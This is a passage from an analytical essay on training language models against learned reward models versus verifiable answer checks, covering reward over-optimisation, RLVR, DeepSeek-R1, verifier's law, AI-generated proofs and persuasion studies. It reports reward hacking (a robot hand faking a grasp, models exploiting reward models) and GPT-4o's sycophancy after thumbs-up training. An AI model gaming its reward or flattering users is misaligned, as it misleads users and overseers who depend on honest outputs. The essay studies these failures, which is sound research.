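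Gao's gold model was itself a learned judge, and a proxy with a similar design may share its mistakes. The experiment therefore measures how a proxy departs from its labels but can't show how the labels depart from what people want. Christiano's team had seen labels fail in this way when a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

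### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The second problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update's results in automatic tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

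A larger reward model might not have helped. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, and people often like being told they are right. Even a perfect predictor of thumbs-ups would therefore reward some flattery. The trial had the same weakness because it also relied on what users liked at the time.

### Karpathy's argument

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy argued in a post on X that RLHF is "just barely" reinforcement learning. He imagined training AlphaGo this way: people would choose between pairs of Go positions, a reward model would learn to imitate their choices, and the program would train to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expected this to fail, because people's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning, and the program would soon find absurd positions that scored well. He said the same happens to language models, which may answer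 with "the the the" and still receive a high score if they are trained for a few hundred steps too many. He still considered RLHF useful, because people find it easier to choose the best of several poems than to write one.

Gao's curves support his argument about the limits of a fixed judge. Christiano's experiments weaken it somewhat, because programs trained for millions of frames against a learned reward while people kept judging their new behaviour. With 1,400 comparisons per task, the simulated robots even did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. But the tasks were simple, and a computer used the true reward to make those comparisons, so they were never wrong. If Go players had kept judging new play, their judgements would still have contained their misunderstandings of Go.

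### Whether learned judges refute the strong form

The strong form is false if evidence other than the training score shows a general method doing well at a task where hard search is known to exploit that score. InstructGPT is such a case. People who had not contributed to its training preferred its answers by a wide margin, mostly on work that no program could score, and Gao's experiment showed that hard search exploits reward models of this kind. If success means large and useful gains, the results from learned judges show that the strong form is false.

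A defender of the thesis might say that the judge was reliable enough for the amount of training done against it. This is true, but it drops the requirement that the score stay correct under hard search. The remaining claim, that a better judge allows more optimisation before results get worse, is close to the weak form of the thesis. The defender could also note that Sutton praised methods that keep improving with computation. Pretraining does, but reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model stops improving results and then makes them worse. To go further, developers need larger judges or more human comparisons, and they have since also tried written rubrics and model graders.

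The evidence is less clear if success means going far beyond the people who judge. These systems easily exceed what their judges could make. Most people who compare pictures can't paint, and people could recognise a robot's backflip without knowing how to control the robot. But in each case the judges could see the quality they were asked about. Leike and colleagues wanted surprises to remain possible, like AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which they say no human would have recommended. AlphaGo could learn the value of such moves because the rules of Go determine who wins. A reward model trained on the preferences of Go players would probably have given that move a low score.

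The same limit applies to assistants. When InstructGPT summarised a text or answered questions about it, it invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Labellers could catch these inventions because they had the text. Someone comparing two plans for a new clinic can tell which is clearer and perhaps which is more sensible, but finding out which clinic would help more patients recover could take years.

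## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025: training on answers a program can check

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning and reported that its results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the exam by comparing numbers.

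OpenAI did not explain how it computed o1's rewards. Within five months, two other groups published their full methods, and both replaced the learned judge with a verifier for problems with known answers.

### Tülu 3 gives the method a name

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, called their version *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It works like the last step of InstructGPT's training but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The language model receives a reward only if its answer passes. Earlier researchers had done this only for mathematics, and Lambert and colleagues added instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

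RLVR came last, after imitation of good answers and then DPO on preferences. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion weights, had these scores after each stage:

| Test | Imitation | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, judged by a language model) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
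| HumanEval+ (programming) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |

Training on preferences greatly improved the chat answers but lowered the score on MATH. RLVR more than made up that loss, but it raised the average across all tests only from 79.6 to 80.7. The score on programming, which was not among the RLVR tasks, fell by a point.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Much larger gains came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. R1 had several further stages of training.

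R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with an answer key or ran the model's code on a set of tests. To score format, it checked that the reasoning was between the required markers.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored final answers or individual steps. Guo and colleagues had observed that such models are open to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model during the process might help, but they thought this would take too much computing power and be too complicated.

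Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent (71.0 in the first version of the paper). Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. Both scores after training are well above the average for human competitors. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Experiments later in 2025 raised doubts about how much of such gains depends on the rewards being correct.

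Guo and colleagues also used learned reward models, which scored helpfulness and safety on general requests in R1's final training stage. They used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This fits what Gao and colleagues had measured with reward models, though it is not a clean experiment because the tasks were different.

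DeepSeek also relaxed the penalty that InstructGPT had used to limit drift from the starting model. For R1-Zero, the penalty was weak, and every 400 steps the team replaced the model used for comparison with the latest one. Over thousands of steps, the model could therefore drift far from where it started. This is possible with an answer key because a program can check the final number equally well however strange the solution before it is.

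### Group-relative training, worked through

Both DeepSeek models were trained with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A right answer to an easy question should count for less than a right answer to a hard one, so training needs an estimate of how well the model usually does on each question. The older method, used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to make this estimate. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward.

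The *advantage* of answer *i* is

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages, with a cap on how much one update can change.

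| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. It reinforces the whole answer, including any bad step that happened to do no harm, much as a win in Go gives credit to every move the winner made.

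If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. MuZero had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. A model that solves a problem 15 per cent of the time will get at least one right answer in about 93 per cent of groups of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 will contain a right answer.

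RLVR therefore needs a capable model to start from. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues say this allowed it to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select from. They also noticed that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Although R1-Zero was given no worked solutions during reinforcement learning, its base model had already been trained on many.

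### What the reward left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. Neither fault affected the reward. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the model slightly less accurate.

R1 also added imitation of written examples and the reward models for helpfulness. It scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero's 77.9, but 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2, the chat test, compared with R1-Zero's 24.7. Training on checkable answers had produced most of the mathematical ability but little of what people look for in a chat assistant.

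The speed of a check mattered as well as its reliability. Software engineering tests take a long time to run, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. R1 was not much better at these tasks than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. This supports the weak form of the claim, since slow tests held back training even though the code could be checked.

### Copying solutions or checking attempts

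A developer without a verifier can collect correct solutions from people or a stronger model and train on them as ordinary text. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training on checked attempts. In the paper's mathematical setup, the copying method gets *n* correct solutions from an expert, while the checking method gets *n* of the model's own attempts, each marked right or wrong. The trained model then has up to *H* tokens to solve a new problem and scores one point for each token remaining when it reaches a correct solution. With *H* = 1,000, a model that gets there after 300 tokens scores about 700.

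They prove that copying can fall short of the best achievable score by an amount proportional to *H*/√*n*, while a simple checking method falls short by at most an amount proportional to *H*/*n*. If *H* and *n* are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants. When *n* grows in proportion to *H*, the gap between the methods grows as √*H*.

The proof depends on two assumptions about the starting model. The first, *heterogeneity*, is that its correct solutions to a problem vary widely in how many tokens they take. A model that copies such solutions learns from short and long ones alike, because no score distinguishes them. The second, *anti-concentration*, is that the starting model has a reasonable chance of producing an attempt slightly better than its own average, since checking can only identify better attempts if the model produces some. The proof also requires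 the expert to behave fairly similarly to the model that copies it.

Setlur and colleagues tested this on the MATH problems using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. For copying, they trained the model on several wrong attempts followed by a correct one, so that it would learn to revise its work. For checking, they trained a second network to predict whether an answer was right and used it to choose the best of several. Checking reached the same accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens per problem, or about a sixth of the training data. It led by 4.7 percentage points on problems where the model's solutions varied most, but trailed copying by 2.1 points where they varied least.

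The researchers chose the best of several answers instead of using full reinforcement learning, which was too expensive at this scale. They did run full reinforcement learning on a small artificial task, where it beat copying by a growing margin as they increased the data and the token limit together. When they raised only the limit, the learned checker became less accurate, and training probably began to exploit the checker's mistakes. Their "verifier" is therefore partly a learned judge, although it learned from an answer key rather than people's preferences.

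DeepSeek's results show why the condition on the expert matters. In the first version of its paper, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and 72.6 per cent when it instead copied solutions that R1 had helped to produce. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because R1 was far stronger than the model copying it. R1 had learned to write those solutions with the help of a verifier, so the copying model benefited from one too.

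### The human work inside the verifier

R1-Zero's rewards needed no human judgement during training because people had prepared problems with checkable answers beforehand. DeepSeek's problems for reinforcement learning on reasoning included 26,000 in mathematics, at least 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. Examiners and competition organisers had written most of the mathematics problems and worked out their answers. DeepSeek selected the problems and left out proofs because they are hard to check.

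Training on programming problems required tests to check the answers. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition websites, Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish their tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The team then ran solutions that people had submitted to the websites, discarded any test that a correct solution failed, and kept those that incorrect solutions failed. For bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek used real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with tests for the repaired program.

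This work is similar to the labelling behind ImageNet, and Brooks would presumably want to count it. It yields more here, because one answer can be used to score any number of different solutions. But a solution that reaches the right number through a bad argument also gets full marks.

### From final answers to proofs

Most research mathematics consists of proofs, which can't be marked with an answer key. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao saw this as an obstacle to training a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A month later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded its proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. OpenAI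 said it had used a general reinforcement learning method but did not disclose how it rewarded proofs in training, so it is unclear whether the training relied on a reliable verifier.

By October 2026, OpenAI's models scored so high on its existing mathematics benchmarks that the benchmarks could no longer show much progress, according to the company's account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had therefore expanded its tests on research problems.

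AI made it easy to produce far more proofs than people could check. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. They found that AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI thought at least six of its own later attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six.

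A proof checker can take over checking each step, but somebody first has to translate the argument into a formal language such as Lean. AI systems can increasingly do this translation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that this ability was changing the field.

### OpenAI's proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal, and most results came from a fixed procedure that used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof.

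A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but was worried about the ones without a Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

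OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any program can solve certain problems. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* and the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describe what OpenAI released and what a program had checked.

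| Claimed result | Released by OpenAI | Formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, 8 September | Paper and Lean proof | Lean proof passes but does not match the paper |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | All manuscripts | About 42% of main results |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, 26 October | Proof and Lean version | Passes, according to OpenAI |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures in geometry and analysis, 26 October | Proof | None reported |
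| Existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, 26 October | Announcement only | None reported |

OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while five physicists decide how to present it. They have said they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

In the Navier–Stokes case, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal argument, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

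Lean also does not measure whether a theorem is worth having. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked through thirty of the October manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought seven were relevant.

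## The pattern stated as a law in 2025, and whether the successes fit it

In 2025 Jason Wei, a Meta researcher who had earlier worked at Google and OpenAI, proposed a general rule that he calls *verifier's law*. He argues that training AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to how easy the results are to check. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

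The law rests on the observation that solving a problem and checking the solution can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Writing an answer key or a good set of software tests before training starts can make checking easier.

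### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties.

1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. **Speed.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. **Low noise.** The score follows the real quality of a solution closely.
5. **Continuous reward.** It is easy to rank several solutions to one problem.

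His explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. He can't mean "proportional" literally, because he gives no unit for either quantity.

Andrej Karpathy published a similar account that November, and the programmer Willison (2025) quoted its central passage on his blog. Karpathy says the best predictor of whether a neural network can learn a job is how verifiable the job is, meaning the extent to which an AI can "practice" it. The environment has to be resettable, so the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each one.

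Wei's list covers only scoring, while Karpathy's also requires that the system be able to start over and try again. A chess program can do this, unlike a government reforming its pensions. But in this passage, Karpathy doesn't require the automatic score to be right. A count of thumbs-up ratings would pass his test, and in 2025 such ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter its users. Wei's fourth property partly addresses this problem, but neither list covers over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues measured in reward models.

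### A packing problem, an essay and a diet

Wei's example of an ideal task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A candidate solution is a list of eleven positions and angles. A program checks that no two hexagons overlap and calculates the side length of the smallest outer hexagon that holds them. The best solution is the one with the shortest outer side.

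He contrasts this with fact-checking an essay and with a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") that takes seconds to propose. His list applies to these three cases roughly as follows.

| Property | Packing hexagons | Writing an essay | Proposing a diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | For most facts, but not for style or insight | For illness and death, less so for enjoyment |
| Speed | Yes | No, a careful check may take hours | No, it takes years |
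| Scale | Yes | Only with more readers | Only with more volunteers |
| Low noise | Yes, apart from rounding | No, good readers disagree | Only in a large trial |
| Continuous reward | Yes, the length of the side | Roughly | Yes, for example years of good health |

The essay and the diet fail for different reasons. People disagree about what makes an essay good. They mostly agree about what a diet is for, but they have to wait to find out whether it worked. A language model can grade essays in seconds, and a blood test can stand in for decades of health, but either score may be wrong.

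In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve cut the side of the outer hexagon in the hexagon problem from 3.943 to 3.931. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of computer programs that each encode a possible solution. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. Wei notes that such a system can "overfit" to one problem without harm, because nobody needs the solution to work anywhere else.

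The user usually supplies the evaluator, and writing a good one can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions, even though running each check took very little computing.

### Failures with a cheap check

Breunig pointed out that Sutton's successes cluster where the objective is easy to quantify. Testing this requires failures as well as successes, and a rule for sorting them. Here, a task counts as easy to check if a program can evaluate attempts reliably and with little compute.

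Failures on tasks with such a check are easy to find. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, although the console counted points perfectly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems and fell short on the other four, although a program could score all nine. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on why AI abilities are so uneven, gives the example of leading models from 2024, which answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice, although a program that draws the lines can compute the answer.

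### Success without one: persuasion

The only direct way to find out whether a conversation changed someone's mind is to hold the conversation and ask. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this 18,978 times in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In most of their experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift relative to a non-political chat.

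| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

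Hackenburg's team used commercial AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without further training, and told them to persuade by providing information. The instruction came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight strategies in experiments with 76,977 people. Providing information worked 27 per cent better than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. This comparison was a search, but it covered only eight candidates and used thousands of human conversations to score them.

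The 2025 team also tried to train for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's belief, then used it to pick the best of at least twelve replies. This added 2.3 points for two open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Training the open models to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no clear gain.

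Nobody trains on persuasion the way DeepSeek trained on mathematics because scoring the conversations would cost too much. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £2.80. R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers in training, and scoring that many conversations would take 1.2 million hours and cost nearly £15 million. Each score would still be noisy, since a person's rating can change for many reasons.

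Persuasion is therefore a better counterexample to the strong form of the claim than chat assistants were. A general method beat leading experts at a task where a person has to spend time scoring each attempt. The developers do not publish everything they trained these models on, but no known way of scoring persuasion works like checking against an answer key. The skill most likely came from pretraining on human text, along with later training for other purposes.

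The AI's advantage was also narrower than the headline result suggests. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. In a follow-up after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero.

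In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. This result also matters for the weak form of the claim, because it shows an untrained skill carrying over from stated opinions to behaviour.

### Failure without one: AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and using the web. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who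 wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no signal inside the model could work after testing a few that failed. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' first approaches, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

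The agents did handle the engineering, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments almost entirely without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. This split fits verifier's law rather well, since a program can check whether code runs but not whether an experiment is worth running. Kirgis and colleagues also list research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster, where agents have reportedly beaten human experts.

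Other failures fit the pattern badly. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which a program can check instantly. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, though they could see how much of their budget remained. These problems seem to come more from poor planning or a failure to keep following instructions than from the lack of a verifier.

A separate copy of the model also reviewed the agents' drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model able to judge research reliably could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether this reviewer was reliable, because both papers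 were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

### The four cells

| | General method succeeded | General method failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap check** | Chess and Go; AlphaEvolve's hexagons; competition mathematics | Montezuma's Revenge for MuZero; *CodeEvolve* on four of nine problems; counting line crossings |
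| **No cheap check** | Chat assistants; persuasion by text | AI agents' answers to two open research questions |

Every cell of the table has an entry, so an easy check is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Whether successes cluster among tasks that are easy to check depends on success rates, which the table doesn't give. Calculating those rates would require knowing how many tasks people had tried in each row, including unpublished attempts.

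### Three other explanations

Wei's own remarks support the first alternative. He says that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have his first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would have difficulty becoming popular. He takes AI's having solved most benchmarks as support for his law. But if only checkable tasks become benchmarks, solved benchmarks will be checkable whether or not checking helps. Suppose AI can do 30 out of 100 checkable tasks and 30 out of 100 uncheckable ones, and researchers document 27 successes of the first kind and 6 of the second. The record would then show more than four checkable successes for every uncheckable one, even though AI is equally good at both kinds of task.

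The best reply to the concern about selection in the record is to look at cases where researchers measured the result regardless of cost. DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on both chat and competition mathematics, so selection can't explain why it did so much worse at chat. The persuasion and research studies also used expensive measurements, but one found a success and the other a failure, so together they don't show a pattern in either direction.

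The pattern may instead reflect where labs spend their money. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, an interview with a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Karpathy (2026) revised his own account of where models succeed, adding to "verifiable" the condition that "labs care". He recalled that OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which many people took for a general advance. Citing public information, he said that someone had added a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining text. The rules of chess were just as clear before the improvement, so their clarity alone would not explain it. Lack of attention from labs could likewise explain why models fail at some tasks whose answers are easy to check. Karpathy's example was a leading model that could rework 100,000 lines of code but advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which would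 leave the car behind.

However, investment partly depends on checking, because developers spend where more training reliably brings better results. There is also evidence from within one company, DeepSeek, which had the computers to train R1 for helpfulness as well as mathematics but kept training against learned judges short to avoid reward hacking. More spending on the same training would not have removed that limit, though it might have bought better judges.

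The third objection is that the law may be circular. In the same interview Karpathy said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested a council of language models to judge writing. If such a council counts as verification, the law excludes almost nothing. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* shows that the meaning of "verifiable" is unclear even in mathematics. A program can mark a competition problem only because it has the answer, and without the answer, checking a solution is almost as hard as finding one. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends on what people prepared beforehand, and after any success a defender of the law can cite that preparation as proof that the task was verifiable. Wei's forecast is similarly hard to refute, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and a defender can claim that any unsolved task is not one of them.

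The law can be tested if verifiability is measured before training starts. Researchers can record how many seconds a check takes, what it costs and how often it agrees with careful experts, including on answers that a system has optimised to score well. A task with an excellent check and no progress would then count against the law, as would a task with a bad check and a lot of progress.

### A prediction made in advance

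According to *AI in 2025*, a summary of one of Wei's talks, he thought AI research could be automated by 2027, while plumbing and hairdressing would probably remain very hard for AI. He also expected faster progress on tasks that are digital, easy for people or rich in data. Plumbing is hard both to do digitally and to score at scale, so a correct forecast about it would not show which feature mattered. The forecast for AI research fits his law poorly, because it is hard to judge whether a research question has a good answer.

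A more informative test would start with, say, 40 digital tasks that AI developers have neglected, chosen to be similar in difficulty for people and in the amount of available data. Outside raters would score each task on Wei's five properties and publish the scores. A research team would then train copies of one model on the tasks, with the same budget for each task, including the work of building a scorer. Independent experts would judge the results on all 40 tasks, however long that took, and the team would publish every result.

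If Wei is right, the gains should rise with the ratings. If investment explains the pattern, the relation should disappear once the budgets are equal. If selective recording explains it, the relation should disappear once all 40 results are public. Fixing the ratings first prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the results. With 40 tasks, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.31, in either direction, one time in twenty.

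That test would leave out abilities that spread from one task to another. In Asterisk's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra proposed watching how well training on games, simulated environments and other easily collected data transfers to messier tasks such as booking flights. If it transfers well, training on checkable tasks could produce skill at tasks that nobody can easily check, as seems to have happened with persuasion. Wei's law might then describe which tasks are easy to train on directly but poorly predict what the trained systems can do.

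## Experiments of 2025 and 2026 that change or remove the verifier

Researchers can isolate the effect of good checking by training copies of one model and changing only how a program scores the answers. The record of past successes doesn't allow this, because money and selective reporting also shaped it. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, using correct answer keys, learned judges, wrong answer keys and coin flips. Scores often rose almost as much without a correct check as with one. This seems to weaken the claim that checking matters, but how much depends on what short training runs on small models measure.

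### A verifier against a reward model

DeepSeek used verifiers for mathematics and reward models for chat, so its results can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the rewards. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Every run in its main experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training method.

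The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The verifier compared the final answer with an answer key, using a small language model for the web questions. The reward model scored the whole reply without an answer key.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
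|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's reply to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

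On MATH500, chat training with a learned judge did about as well as mathematics training with an answer key. The gap was 0.6 points, or three problems, while two runs of another set-up that differed only in their random seed were 2 points apart. Mathematics training with an answer key did slightly better on the harder AIME problems.

The reward mattered much more for chat. Neither run with a verifier scored above 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, and General-Reasoner, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3. The reward model helped most when the prompts were open-ended. It added 12.7 points on web questions but only 4.4 on mathematics problems, probably because replies to a competition problem differ little apart from the final answer.

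A model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern. Training with the verifier on mathematics gave 82.4 on MATH500 and 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2, while training with the reward model on chat gave 81.0 and 63.6. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, provides weaker evidence that a verifier is unnecessary, because both rewards did little for its mathematics. Its chat score again rose most with the reward model, but its MATH500 score started at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8 whatever the reward.

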